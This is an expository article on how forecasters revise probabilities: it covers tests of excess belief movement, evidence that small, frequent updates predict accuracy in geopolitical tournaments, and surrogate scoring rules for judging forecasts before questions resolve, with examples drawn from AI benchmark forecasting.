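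One sequence of forecasts therefore proves very little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two first tosses are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, but no single run produces that amount. Movement is more uneven in the chief executive example. In the 70% of years without a resignation, monthly revisions produce a total movement of about 0.008, against an initial uncertainty of 0.21. In the other years, the final jump makes movement far larger than 0.21.

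Augenblick and Rabin show that a single sequence of forecasts can be suspicious if it swings enough. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. There is no similar limit for too little movement, as we saw with the uneventful years. For ordinary use, they recommend pooling questions until the total movement is at least 3, which takes about 16 resolved questions that start at 25%. The usual significance test assumes that the questions are independent, so 16 related AI questions would not be enough.

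Careless data entry inflates the result, because a random error in one forecast adds a false movement away from the forecaster's real belief and another back to it. The effect is modest unless the errors are large. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, errors that spread most reports over a range of 10 points around a true 50% added 2% to movement, and a range of 20 points added 8%. When they applied the test to 3,408 forecasters from the geopolitical tournaments, they found 20% too much movement, more than plausible entry errors could explain. The same inflation complicates the results of *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to the beliefs of language-model agents.

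A forecaster can pass the test without being well informed. One who enters 30% on the first day and never returns will pass, provided that about 30% of such events happen, because she has missed all the news without misreading any of it.

### Too little and too much

Psychologists have found that people sometimes revise their estimates too little and sometimes too much. In the 1960s Ward Edwards described people as conservative, meaning that they revised in the right direction but not far enough. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later described anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to the starting number. But they also found that people give too much weight to information that is recent, vivid or easy to remember, which suggests that news can move a forecast too far.

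The strength of the evidence explains much of the conflict. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, ran a version of the classic experiment in which a participant sees a chip from one of two bags and judges which bag it came from. If one bag is 60% red and the other 40% red, a red chip should raise the probability of the redder bag from 50% to 60%. Earlier experiments had almost always used evidence at least this strong. A survey that Augenblick and colleagues cite covers more than 500 treatments from such experiments, none with weaker evidence, so it could hardly have found overreaction to weak evidence.

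Augenblick and colleagues tested how 500 people reacted to evidence of 16 different strengths. They reacted too little when the correct answer was 67% or more and too much when it was below 60%, treating the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. Overreaction changed to underreaction at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The researchers fitted a curve in which perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76, where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies that curve to a forecast of 30%.

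| Likelihood ratio of the news | Correct new forecast | New forecast with the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| 1.5 | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 69.2% |

The participants all started from 50%, so the last column assumes that people misjudge news in the same way when they start from 30%. On that assumption, underreacting to strong news does far more harm each time, but weak news arrives much more often, and the small errors from overreacting to it can accumulate. In further treatments, people also reacted too little to the number of signals. Someone forecasting AI progress with the same habits would overreact to each minor announcement but not move far enough when ten of them agree.

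Drawing chips from bags for small rewards is very different from forecasting. To test the pattern with more at stake, Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to prices from a sports-betting market and from options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was distant and daily news carried little information about it. In the options market, movement in the last two weeks was no greater than the fall in uncertainty. Many AI questions have distant deadlines, so forecasters may overreact early on in the same way. However, prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and are only a rough guide to what any individual believes.

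People who overreact to news can still be underconfident. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models a person who gives too little weight to what she believed before. Her beliefs move too much with each piece of news, yet they are too moderate on average, and good news can even lower them. For example, a forecaster at 90% has odds of 9. If she gives them half their proper weight, she in effect starts from their square root, 3. Mildly favourable news with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 then takes her to odds of 4.5, or 82%, instead of the correct 93%. An AI forecaster who answers each month's question from the latest headlines, without looking at her previous number, risks this mistake.

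### Should good forecasting look like many tiny steps?

Thomas Kwa's forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues for frequent small revisions. "AI doom" here means a catastrophe that humanity does not survive. If a probability starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%, it takes about 2,500 steps on average. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five revisions a week. The movement test gives the same figure, because the initial uncertainty is 0.25 and each one-point step uses up 0.0001 of it.

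One reply was that rationality does not require steps of any particular size. The next forecast must equal the current one on average, but the changes can be many and small or few and large. A single 10-point step contributes as much movement as a hundred one-point steps. In the extreme case where no evidence arrives until the catastrophe happens or ten years pass, the forecast would drift down by only about a tenth of a point a week.

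Kwa conceded that large events would account for some of the movement and reduce the number of small steps. His conclusion still holds if they account for a fair amount of it. If 10-point jumps make up half of the movement, there will be about a dozen of them in ten years, but the other half still allows for 1,250 one-point steps, or more than two a week. He is probably right that someone who follows AI closely and never changes her number is missing something.

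It is harder to say whether people can make such small revisions well. Moving from 50% to 51% is correct for news with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, but participants in the chip experiment reacted about twice as strongly as they should have to evidence in that range. Doubling the size of every step roughly quadruples the movement. A forecaster who looks for a reason to move each week could easily do worse than one who saves up minor news and considers it together once a month.

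Updating in small steps among several hypotheses can also go wrong, because it assumes that the correct one is among them, as the forum post *update more slowly* warns. A forecaster who hears of a startling score may compare only "progress is fast" with "progress is slow", when the real cause is a harness that gave the model more help or test problems that leaked into the training data. Looking for such causes for five minutes may change the likelihood ratio more than careful arithmetic would.

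### Lumps and trickles in AI news

News about benchmarks often arrives in large, infrequent pieces. The top score can stay unchanged for months, and then a laboratory releases a model and the answer to a forecasting question becomes nearly certain within a day. Corrections can be just as abrupt, as when METR revised its time horizons. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their findings on small updates may not hold where information arrives in a few highly informative pieces, as in clinical drug trials. A question about one benchmark with a close deadline is similar.

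Other AI news arrives gradually. Investment plans, chip deliveries, research papers and remarks by lab staff each shift the odds a little, as does the passing of time. Forecasts about AGI or AI's effects on employment depend mostly on this kind of news.

The same event can justify a large update on one question and a small one on another. A score of 48% in March is strong evidence that some system will reach 50% by December, but it might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 for a question about AGI by 2040. If everyone knew that a strong model was coming in March, the forecast should move mainly in response to the difference between its score and the expected one.

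### A procedure for revising

Suppose the forecaster last said 30% three months ago, and a laboratory now announces that its new model scores 46% on benchmark X. She could proceed as follows.

1. Read the question's rules again. The laboratory used its own harness, and the question counts only the public leaderboard, so the official score may be lower.
2. Allow for the time that has passed. She expected most of the chance to come late in the period, so three quiet months take her only from 30% to 28%.
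3. Look for other explanations of the news, then estimate how likely it was under each answer. She settles on 45% if the answer will be "yes" and 15% if it will be "no", a ratio of 3.
4. Multiply the odds. They go from 0.39 to 1.17, which gives a forecast of 54%. Had she chosen a ratio of 2 or 4, the result would have been 44% or 61%, so decimals would be pointless.
5. Ask what she would have done without the news. By her own estimates, the lack of any such announcement should have lowered her forecast from 28% to 20%. If she would have left it at 28%, a ratio of 3 is too high.
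6. Write down the new forecast and the reasons for it. When the leaderboard later confirms the score, she can then see that she has already counted most of that news, and move only for the doubt about the harness that it removes.

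## Testing whether forecasters who move in small steps are more accurate

If the way forecasters revise their forecasts is a guide to their accuracy, an organiser can pick out the best forecasters on a panel before any question resolves. Atanasov and colleagues tested this in 2020 on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Their study is the main source of the claim that accurate forecasters update in small, frequent steps.

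Theory did not settle in advance whether forecasters who make smaller updates would be more accurate. If most people update too little, as Edwards believed, then those who make larger updates are closer to Bayes' rule and should score better. Smaller updates should score better if most people overreact to news. Small updates might also come from people whose first forecasts were good enough to need little correction.

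### How the study measured updating

The data cover 481 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. The forecasters worked alone and could not see each other's answers. The main analysis includes the 515 people who changed their forecast on at least ten questions. On average, they answered 113 questions and updated their forecasts on 43 of them.

The paper illustrates its three measures with the same invented forecaster as before. She is forecasting whether Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020, and she enters 25% twice before updating to 45% and then to 9%.

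- Her update frequency is 3, because she has made three different forecasts, counting the first. The repeated 25% does not count.
- Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeats the one before it.
- Her update magnitude is 28 points, the average of a 20-point rise and a 36-point fall.

The researchers average the magnitude of a forecaster's updates within each question, then across questions. Someone who makes four 5-point updates on one question and a single 25-point update on another therefore has a magnitude of 15 points, although her five updates average 9. A question she answers only once counts as a frequency of 1 and is excluded from her magnitude.

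Measuring updates and accuracy on the same questions would be misleading, because a surprise can affect both. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then becomes almost certain has to make a large update, and her early forecasts also score badly. Atanasov and colleagues therefore randomly split each person's questions in half. They measured updating on one half and accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They scored accuracy with standardized daily Brier scores, so nobody gained by choosing easy questions.

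### Which forecasters scored better

The size of forecasters' updates on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.45 with their Brier scores on the other half. Lower Brier scores are better, so people who made larger updates tended to be less accurate. The correlation for update frequency was −0.32, so people who updated more often tended to be more accurate.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful, but an organiser who relies on it will still often be wrong. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, and he takes two forecasters at random and picks the one with the smaller updates, he will have picked the more accurate one about 65% of the time. Picking the one who updates more often would succeed about 60% of the time. Picking the one with the better past scores would succeed about 77% of the time, since accuracy in the two halves had a correlation of 0.75.

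"Small" and "frequent" are relative here. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, a first answer and one update, and moved 20 points at a time. The researchers divided people at the median on each measure, so "frequent" meant more than 1.6 forecasts per question and "small" meant less than 19 points. These figures don't show that accurate forecasters moved by a point or two every few days.

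| Updates | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Each Brier score in the table equals 0.583, plus the calibration error, minus the discrimination (apart from rounding). The 0.583 depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every group. The best and worst groups differ by 0.140, of which 0.119 comes from discrimination and 0.021 from calibration. People who made small, frequent updates did better mainly because they were better at telling which events would happen. Small updates alone did not guarantee a good score, since people who made them infrequently did slightly worse than people who made large updates often.

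How often people confirmed a forecast, by re-entering the old one, had almost no correlation with accuracy by itself (0.04). However, among people with the same update frequency and magnitude, those who confirmed more were slightly less accurate. The overall correlation hid this because people who updated often also confirmed more often. Atanasov and colleagues estimate each effect for an otherwise average, untrained forecaster, whose Brier score would be 0.36. Her predicted score improves to 0.33 if her update magnitude is 10 points instead of 20, and worsens to 0.39 if it is 31. It improves from 0.39 to 0.33 if she makes 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.1, but only from 0.37 to 0.35 if her confirmation rate is 1% instead of 37%.

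Once the organiser knows how accurate people have been, the size of their updates tells him little more. When the researchers added past accuracy to their model, the coefficient on magnitude fell from 0.098 to 0.024, while past accuracy had a coefficient of 0.173. The remaining effect is in the same direction as before, with larger updates predicting worse scores. (The paper's text gives this coefficient a minus sign, but that is a misprint. In the table it is positive, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.042.)

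The main sample leaves out forecasts that people made after becoming superforecasters, and the paper analyses 175 superforecasters separately. They made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by an average of 11 points per update. Among them, those who made smaller updates were still more accurate, and the relationship was about as strong as in the main sample. The link between accuracy and how often they updated was weaker and could have been due to chance, perhaps because a sixth forecast on a question adds less than the second one does. The superforecasters also worked in teams of 12 to 15 people, so their averages do not show how they would have updated alone.

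### Good starts and later improvement

Small updates were mainly a sign of a good first forecast. When Atanasov and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the coefficient on update magnitude was 0.121. It was 0.044 for their last forecasts, and close to zero in the final third of the time a question was open.

Suppose two forecasters are asked about an event that later happens, and both reach 95% shortly before the question closes. One started at 80% and had to move 15 points, while the other started at 30% and had to move 65. The first forecaster has smaller updates and a better score because her starting forecast was closer to the outcome.

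Update frequency had the opposite pattern. Frequent updaters were no more accurate than others at the start, but they followed the news and corrected themselves, and by their last forecast they were clearly more accurate (coefficient −0.181).

The two habits were also found in somewhat different people. Frequent updaters logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a questionnaire about open-mindedness. Incremental updaters, who made smaller updates than others, did better on tests of reasoning but did not read more news. In Scientific American, Atanasov compares frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and incremental updaters to the hare, because the incremental updaters started well without working especially hard.

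How often forecasters updated and how small their updates were had little to do with each other, as differences in one accounted for less than 8% of the differences in the other. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers had considered, in which careful readers notice many minor developments and so make many small updates, while people who read only the front page react to a few big stories. If that were the main reason, frequent updates and small updates should nearly always occur together.

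### Would smaller updates have helped?

Comparing forecasters cannot show whether any one of them would improve by making smaller updates. To test this, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger, then scored the final forecast on each question. With updates 30% larger, the invented forecaster in the Assad example would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. With updates 30% smaller, she would have gone from 25% to 39% and then to about 14%.

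Shrinking the updates made scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20 to 30% made scores 0.3% better on average. Larger updates would also have improved incremental updaters' scores by about 0.7%. 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones.

"Make smaller updates" is therefore poor advice on this evidence. A forecaster who starts at 30% and correctly concludes that the news justifies 54% will not become more accurate by stopping at 40%. An organiser can improve accuracy far more by selecting incremental updaters than by adjusting people's updates. The final forecasts of incremental updaters had an average Brier score of 0.22, about a quarter lower than the 0.29 for people who made large updates. Enlarging everyone's updates could improve scores by only 0.3%.

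The simulation suggests that forecasters moved slightly too little, but their forecasts moved too much according to Augenblick and Rabin's test of excess movement, reported in the paper's appendix. The excess was 0.074 for people who made large updates and 0.006 for incremental updaters, which is close to the ideal of zero.

These results are compatible because a forecaster can swing back and forth too much and still finish too close to where she began. The simulation multiplies every update by the same factor and scores only the last forecast, so only the net change from the first forecast to the last matters. In the Assad example, the forecaster ended 16 points below her starting point, and the rise to 45% along the way made no difference. The movement test counts every step, so both the rise and the fall matter.

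The test counts the final move from the last forecast to the outcome, so overconfidence can also look like volatility. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to events that happen 80% of the time, and never revises. Her initial uncertainty is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048, but her average movement when the questions resolve is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.183, so the test would find excess movement of 0.135. This may be why infrequent updaters had more excess movement (0.044) than frequent updaters (0.024).

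### The training experiment

As part of the study, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to a roughly hour-long training course. The course taught them to start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, combine information from several sources and revise in response to news. For example, a forecaster who saw two conflicting election polls should average them rather than trust the one she preferred. The course did not tell anyone to make smaller updates.

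Training improved accuracy by about 8 to 10% in each of the four seasons. In the main sample, trained forecasters also made 12% smaller updates, about 19 points instead of 22. They updated 15% more often, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

Atanasov and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain in accuracy from training came through each habit. They estimated how much training changed each habit and how strongly the habit predicted accuracy among people with the same training, then combined the two estimates. They attribute 29% of the gain to smaller updates (confidence interval 9% to 55%), 17% to more frequent updates (the interval includes zero), and almost none to confirmations.

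The 29% is weaker evidence than the effect of training itself. Randomization made the trained and untrained groups alike in other respects, so a difference in accuracy between them is probably due to the training. But nobody randomly assigned people to make small or large updates. The second half of the calculation compares people who happened to update differently, and they may also differ in intelligence or in the quality of their first forecasts.

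Suppose training did nothing except teach people to use base rates. A forecaster who would have started at 50% on an unlikely event might now start at 20%. Her score improves from the first day, and she has only 20 points to fall instead of 50. The mediation analysis would attribute part of her improvement to her smaller updates, even though the better starting forecast caused both. This is a serious possibility because small updates were mainly a sign of good first forecasts. The paper's conclusion that smaller updates "in turn boosted accuracy" is therefore too strong.

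Another problem is that the sample includes only people who revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. If training persuaded some less committed volunteers to keep revising, the trained and untrained people in the sample were no longer fully comparable. A direct test would give everyone the same training, then advise a randomly chosen group to make smaller updates.

### Where the pattern may not hold

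Most questions in the tournament asked whether something would change by a deadline. Of the questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended without a change. A forecaster who habitually gave low probabilities to change would have scored well and needed only small updates as the deadline approached. Splitting the questions at random cannot remove this advantage, because most questions in both halves would still end without a change.

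The paper's breakdown by type of question adds to this concern. On questions about timing that ended with the status quo, which made up 73% of the total, the coefficient on magnitude was 0.087. On the rest it was 0.028, which was not distinguishable from zero. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those questions to be included, so the estimate is imprecise. Even so, Atanasov and colleagues are too confident when they say their results would hold if more questions had ended in change.

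This matters for AI because benchmark questions often resolve with a change from the status quo. If a system passes a threshold that most people thought was out of reach, a forecaster who had lowered their probability of that outcome from 5% to 3% gets a very bad score despite having made a very small update.

Sudden changes are a related difficulty. Atanasov and colleagues cite Massey and Wu's work on regime shifts (abrupt changes in the process that produces events) and extend their own warning about drug trials to professional sport, where one incident can change the course of a game or a season. They doubt that a lack of sudden changes explains their result, because the tournament included volatile subjects such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. But most of the tournament's questions ended without a change.

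A 2009 study of supply-chain planning by Fildes and colleagues seems to contradict the finding. According to Atanasov and colleagues, it found that when experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts, small changes made them worse and large ones improved them. Atanasov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. People may be better at judging how far to trust their own earlier forecasts than a model's. The experts may also have made small changes to show their employers that they were paying attention.

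Some AI forecasters are in a similar position to those planners. An analyst who extends a trend in benchmark scores and then adds two points because of a rumour is adjusting a model's forecast. The tournament result is therefore not evidence that her small adjustment makes the forecast more accurate.

Accuracy may also depend on the direction of an adjustment. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) cites Fildes and colleagues for the view that upward adjustments are more prone to optimism and overreaction than downward ones. It therefore predicts that forecasters who describe adjusting downwards in their written explanations will be more accurate. This prediction is hard to apply to probabilities, because rewording a question from "Will any system pass?" to "Will every system fail?" turns every upward update into a downward one.

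### Replications and later work

The finding on frequency has more support than the finding on magnitude. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) had already reported a correlation of −0.49 between update frequency and Brier score among 743 participants in the first two years of the tournament, stronger than the −0.32 in the later study. But both studies used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, so they are not independent.

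In the main follow-up, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected 89 published correlations between forecasters' characteristics and their accuracy. The only ones for update magnitude come from the 2020 study. They then reanalysed that study's 515 forecasters and again found a correlation of 0.45. This confirms the calculation but does not show that the result would recur with other people or other questions.

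Their reanalysis is more useful for comparing update magnitude with other signs of skill. Scores on reasoning tests had a correlation of −0.27 with the Brier score, while political knowledge had a correlation of only −0.10. Having an advanced degree (0.01) and self-rated expertise (0.00) had almost no correlation with the score. When Atanasov asked 30 Twitter users which of four traits was most closely linked to accuracy, fewer than a fifth chose update magnitude.

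A measure of how close people's forecasts are to the group's combined forecast did better, with a correlation of 0.60 with the Brier score, and it can be calculated before the outcomes are known. It overlaps heavily with update magnitude, so an organiser who has one learns less from adding the other. Atanasov and Himmelstein fitted models that drop a predictor unless it adds enough to the others. In the models without data on past accuracy, closeness to the group on first forecasts had weights of 0.137 and 0.098 in the two halves of the data, while magnitude had weights of 0.004 and 0.040. The weights for frequency were more consistent, at −0.031 and −0.033.

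In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied who forecasts well using the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament with new forecasters and new questions. They found that skill was stable and that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. These results support the idea that organisers can identify good forecasters early, but they do not test whether forecasters who move in small steps are more accurate.

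Other sources repeat the finding without testing it. A talk by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, lists revising in small steps among the known predictors of accuracy and ranks past accuracy above all of them. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, some of the top 1 to 2% of forecasters on the Foretell platform say they update frequently and gradually. Their descriptions may well be accurate, but nobody asked the weaker forecasters, who might have said the same.

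None of these studies reports the relationship between update size and accuracy on AI questions alone. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the evidence on what predicts individual skill as relatively thin outside geopolitics and economics.

### Using the measures on a panel

To use these measures, organisers must let people answer the same question more than once and must save every entry with its date. They should keep confirmations separate from updates, because counting them as zero-point updates would make stubborn forecasters look incremental. They should also remove obvious typing errors, which create false updates.

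The result also depends on how many questions each forecaster has updated on. In the 2020 study, the coefficient on magnitude was 0.057 among forecasters who had updated on at least two questions and 0.098 among those who had updated on at least ten. Ten is a reasonable minimum, but if forecasts on ten AI questions all change on the day of one model release, they mostly reflect a single reaction. An organiser should therefore spread the questions over different subjects and months.

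Comparisons between panel members should also use the same questions over the same period. Someone who forecasts only slow-moving questions about regulation will make smaller updates than someone who forecasts benchmark scores, whatever their skill. One remedy is to subtract the panel's average update magnitude on each question from each member's before averaging across questions, although the 2020 study did not do this. Low probabilities can also distort the comparison. A forecaster who gives 1% to every disaster can lower her forecasts by at most one percentage point, so her updates will look small even if she ignores all the evidence.

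The organiser can then look for people who revisit their forecasts often and usually change them only modestly. He might invite them to the next round, read their reasons first or give their forecasts somewhat more weight. He should not exclude someone for a single large update, because a major announcement may have justified it. As questions resolve, he should rely increasingly on people's accuracy scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein call accuracy over dozens of resolved questions the gold standard, and suggest behavioural measures mainly when no such record exists yet.

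Rewarding panel members for making small updates would be unwise. A forecaster who wants to move from 30% to 50% could enter 32% today, 34% tomorrow and so on for ten days. Her update magnitude would fall from 20 points to 2, and she would make 11 forecasts on that question instead of 2. She would look like an ideal forecaster, but the panel would be using a number she did not believe for nine days.

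## Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

While a question is still open, the size and frequency of a forecaster's updates give an organiser some idea of the forecaster's accuracy, but they don't score the forecast itself. Surrogate scoring rules are meant to do that. Liu and colleagues score each forecast against a noisy stand-in for the answer, such as a provisional verdict or another panel member's opinion, and correct the result for how often the stand-in is wrong. If the method's assumptions hold, the corrected score equals, on average, the score the forecast would get against the actual answer.

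### A stand-in with known error rates

Suppose an official evaluator will take a year to confirm whether any system passed 50% on benchmark X. Meanwhile, a consultant gives the organiser a verdict of "yes" or "no". The organiser knows the consultant's error rates from past cases. The consultant says "no" 20% of the time when the true answer is yes (e1 = 0.2), and "yes" 10% of the time when the true answer is no (e0 = 0.1).

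Treating the consultant's verdict as the answer would distort the scores. A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.08 if the answer is yes and 1.28 if it is no. When the answer is yes, the consultant is wrong one time in five, so the forecast would average 0.32 instead of 0.08. Forecasters would also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. A forecaster who believes the probability of a yes is 80% expects the consultant to say "yes" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%, so she would get the best expected score by reporting 66%.

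Liu and colleagues instead calculate one score for each verdict, chosen so that the averages come out right. Let S(yes) and S(no) be the Brier scores that a forecast would get under each true answer, and let R(yes) and R(no) be its corrected scores after each verdict. If the true answer is yes, the consultant says "yes" with probability 1 − e1 and "no" with probability e1. The average corrected score should then equal S(yes):

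(1 − e1) R(yes) + e1 R(no) = S(yes)

If the true answer is no, the same reasoning gives

e0 R(yes) + (1 − e0) R(no) = S(no)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

R(yes) = [(1 − e0) S(yes) − e1 S(no)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

R(no) = [(1 − e1) S(no) − e0 S(yes)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Adding (1 − e1)R(yes) and e1R(no) verifies the first equation. The S(no) terms cancel, and the coefficient of S(yes) is [(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1e0] / (1 − e0 − e1), which equals 1.

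For the 80% forecast, R(yes) is (0.9 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 1.28) / 0.7 = −0.263, and R(no) is (0.8 × 1.28 − 0.1 × 0.08) / 0.7 = 1.451.

| True answer | Average corrected score | True Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 × (−0.263) + 0.2 × 1.451 | 0.08 |
| No | 0.1 × (−0.263) + 0.9 × 1.451 | 1.28 |

A single forecast can score −0.263, which is better than a perfect Brier score of 0. This odd-looking result offsets the 1.451 that a good forecast gets when the consultant is wrong.

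The correction works with any proper scoring rule. It leaves expected scores unchanged, so forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. It fails if e0 and e1 add up to exactly 1, because the consultant then says "yes" equally often whatever the truth is. A consultant who is usually wrong is as useful as one who is usually right, provided the organiser knows which. Given the true answer, the consultant's mistakes must also be unrelated to what the forecaster knows. The correction fails if, for example, both trust the same misleading rumour.

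Corrected scores are noisy even when the correction's assumptions hold. When the answer is yes, the corrected score for a forecast of 80% has a standard deviation of 0.69 around its average of 0.08. Over 100 independent questions, the average would still have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is half the gap between the best and worst groups of updaters in the Good Judgment Project's data. The noise grows as e0 + e1 gets closer to 1, because the formula divides by a smaller number.

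### Using the panel as its own stand-in

Few organisers have a consultant with known error rates, but all of them have the panel's other forecasts. The full method of Liu and colleagues draws its stand-in for the unknown answer from those forecasts.

1. The organiser gives each question to at least three forecasters, chosen at random.
2. To score one of them, he picks another at random and turns that person's forecast into a "yes" or "no" by lottery. A forecast of 70% becomes "yes" with a 70% chance.
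3. He estimates e0 and e1 from the other forecasters' answers to all the questions.
4. He applies the correction. If 1 − e0 − e1 is very close to zero, he gives a score of zero.

In terms of the error rates, the others' forecasts now average 1 − e1 for events that happen and e0 for events that do not. The formula therefore divides by the difference between these averages, which measures the panel's discrimination.

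The organiser cannot calculate these averages directly, since he does not yet know which events will happen. He can, however, see how often the forecasters agree. Suppose a fraction p of the questions will resolve "yes", and he draws a "yes" or "no" from each of three forecasters on every question. He should then find:

- one given answer is "yes" on a fraction p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0 of the questions;
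- two are both "yes" on p(1 − e1)² + (1 − p)e0²;
- all three are "yes" on p(1 − e1)³ + (1 − p)e0³.

The squares and cubes are correct only if the forecasters make their mistakes independently. If p is 15% and the error rates are the consultant's, the three fractions are 20.5%, 10.45% and 7.765%. Two forecasters who knew nothing about the outcomes would both say "yes" on only 0.205², or 4.2%, of the questions, rather than 10.45%, so the extra agreement must come from something they have all noticed. With three equations and three unknowns, the organiser can solve for e1 = 0.2, e0 = 0.1 and p = 15%. A fourth or fifth forecaster's answer would add no useful equation.

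However, a second solution produces the same pattern of agreement, in which 85% of the questions will resolve "yes" and the panel is usually wrong, with e1 = 0.9 and e0 = 0.8. The organiser therefore has to know from elsewhere whether more or less than half of the questions will resolve "yes", though he does not need the exact share. If it is exactly half, this knowledge cannot separate the two solutions. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, suggest moving the share away from half by adding questions whose answers the organiser already knows.

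In practice, the organiser has a limited number of questions, so his estimates of the error rates will be somewhat off. Part of the error in these estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving that part takes four times as many questions. The rest shrinks as the panel grows.

### What the method assumes and what it promises

The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove depends on the following assumptions.

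- The questions are independent and similar in advance, so each forecaster is equally skilled on all of them. The chance of a "yes" may vary between questions, but the forecasts each person makes must follow the same overall pattern.
- Once the true answer to a question is fixed, what one forecaster knows about it is unrelated to what any other forecaster knows.
- The share of questions that resolve "yes" is not exactly half, and the organiser knows which side of half it is on.
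- Each forecaster uses the same reporting strategy on every question, whether that is honesty or some fixed way of exaggerating.
- Each forecaster knows something relevant, and the others' average forecast differs between events that happen and events that do not.
- Forecasters try to get the best expected score.
- Every question has at least three forecasts, and there are infinitely many questions and forecasters. A large finite number is enough if the scoring rule has an upper and lower limit (as the Brier score does) and people report rounded probabilities, such as whole percentages.

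Under these assumptions, the method has dominant uniform strategy truthfulness: if people apply the same strategy to every question, an honest forecaster gets the best expected score whatever strategies the others use. Liu and Chen explain that in most earlier methods of scoring people against their peers, honesty was guaranteed to be the best reply only if the other forecasters were honest too. They cite experiments in which people settled on dishonest patterns more often than on the honest one. With surrogate scores, other people's dishonesty changes the error rates, which the organiser estimates and corrects for. If it makes the others' forecasts completely uninformative, everyone scores zero and honesty is no worse than any other strategy.

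The property does not cover a forecaster who is honest about benchmarks but adjusts her answers about AGI to match her public statements. It also does not cover people who coordinate through a shared cue, such as a popular blog they all follow. According to Liu and colleagues, no method can guarantee honest forecasts in that situation without access to the answers. And since the property concerns expected scores, a prize for the best surrogate score would again give forecasters an incentive to gamble, as any such contest does.

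### Tests on 14 sets of human forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 existing datasets to see how it performs when its assumptions hold only roughly, comparing the surrogate scores with the true ones. Four of the datasets came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The other seven came from MIT studies in which students and laboratory staff answered questions about state capitals, the prices of artworks and general trivia. The researchers used only yes-or-no questions and excluded anyone who had answered fewer than 15. Each dataset had between 44 and 203 questions and between 20 and 3,086 forecasters. Liu and colleagues do not describe any of the datasets as covering AI.

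On average, surrogate scores rose in step with true Brier scores but were too low. The fitted line was

surrogate score = 0.744 × true score + 0.014

so someone with a true score of 0.30 could expect a surrogate score of about 0.24. An organiser could correct most of this by multiplying all the scores by about 1.25, which changes neither the rankings nor the incentives. The researchers fitted the line to the averages of groups of forecasters with similar true scores, so it does not show how far individuals were from it.

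Correlations within each dataset are more useful for judging how well the method ranks individuals. Surrogate and true scores had a correlation above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 datasets, both for the Brier score and for two other scoring rules. Of the forecasters in the top 10% by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top 10% by true Brier score, compared with 10% under random selection. In the seven smaller datasets, however, the top 10% was only two to five people.

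Liu and colleagues also tested four rival methods. The closest rival, proxy scoring, skips the correction and scores each forecast against the group's average forecast after moving that average away from 50% (from 70% to 84%, for example). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the other three, which reward particular patterns of agreement between forecasters and were not designed to reproduce Brier scores. With the full data, surrogate scores correlated strongly with the true scores in more datasets than any rival did.

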